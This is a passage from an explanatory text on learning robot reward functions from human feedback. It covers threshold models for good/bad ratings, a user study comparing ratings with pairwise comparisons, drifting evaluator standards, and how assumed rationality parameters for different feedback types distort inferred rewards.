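where k represents how reliable the evaluator is. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip. Rating a clip thus amounts to comparing it with an imagined clip that is only just good enough. With k = 30 and a boundary at 0.6, a clip at 0.7 gets a "good" 95% of the time.

The method places the boundary so that the numbers of clips on each side match the numbers of "bad" and "good" ratings. If a lenient evaluator calls 70% of clips good, the boundary drops until 70% of them lie above it. The learner can therefore handle a strict or lenient evaluator, as long as that person's standard doesn't change.

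In the user study, 20 people with no experience of the tasks taught a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked almost the same. People also found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

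For running and swimming, systems trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, though one participant's ratings for the running robot led to a very poor result. When White and colleagues looked only at the three most successful participants in each task, the systems trained on ratings did better, but choosing participants by their results makes this weak evidence. Backflips had no score, but the researchers judged that the best one learned from ratings looked better.

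Ratings can also show that both clips are bad, which comparisons can't. But if both clips are rated "good", the learner doesn't learn which is better. More rating levels would help, but only if people can use them consistently. When one of the researchers rated a running robot's clips on scales with two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. With simulated evaluators, more levels helped one robot and hurt another. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings for a quick overall picture and switching to comparisons for finer distinctions, but they have not tested this.

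They also leave open how much fatigue and changing standards matter, though these could be the main weakness of ratings. A gradual shift in standards would do more harm than the erratic scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Suppose evaluators call a clip good if its quality is above 0.4 at the start of training, but above 0.7 once the robot has improved. A clumsy early clip at 0.5 is labeled "good", and a much better late clip at 0.65 is labeled "bad". For a learner that assumes a fixed threshold, these labels are evidence that the robot should move as it did at the start. Comparing the two clips directly would avoid the error.

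### A separate reliability for each type

Jeon and colleagues' single formula lets a learner combine different types of feedback, but it needs a rationality parameter β for each type. People may be much more reliable when they compare clips than when they steer a robot. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) examines how the assumed level of rationality affects learning.

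A wrong β does no harm if it scales every reward by the same factor, but with several types of feedback it can inflate some rewards and shrink others. Suppose a person gives comparisons with β = 2 and demonstrations with β = 0.5. Avoiding a spill is worth 2 to them, and saving a minute is worth 1. The learner's only data on spills come from demonstrations, where the log-odds of the better choice are 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its only data on time come from comparisons, where the log-odds are 2 × 1 = 2. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it infers that saving a minute is worth twice as much as avoiding a spill, and the robot will spill a drink to save a minute.

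Developers can estimate β for each type of feedback from a practice task whose reward everyone knows, such as the van game. If two options differ by 1 in reward and a person picks the better one 88% of the time when comparing clips, their β for comparisons is about 2. If they pick the better one 62% of the time when steering, their β for steering is about 0.5. Similarly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the scale of the known rewards that best fitted the answers from each group of participants.

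The estimate applies to the real task only if the person is about as reliable there as in practice. It also misses systematic errors. The driver who always brakes too late at one bend may get a high β from practice on straight roads, which would make the learner more confident in the wrong goal.
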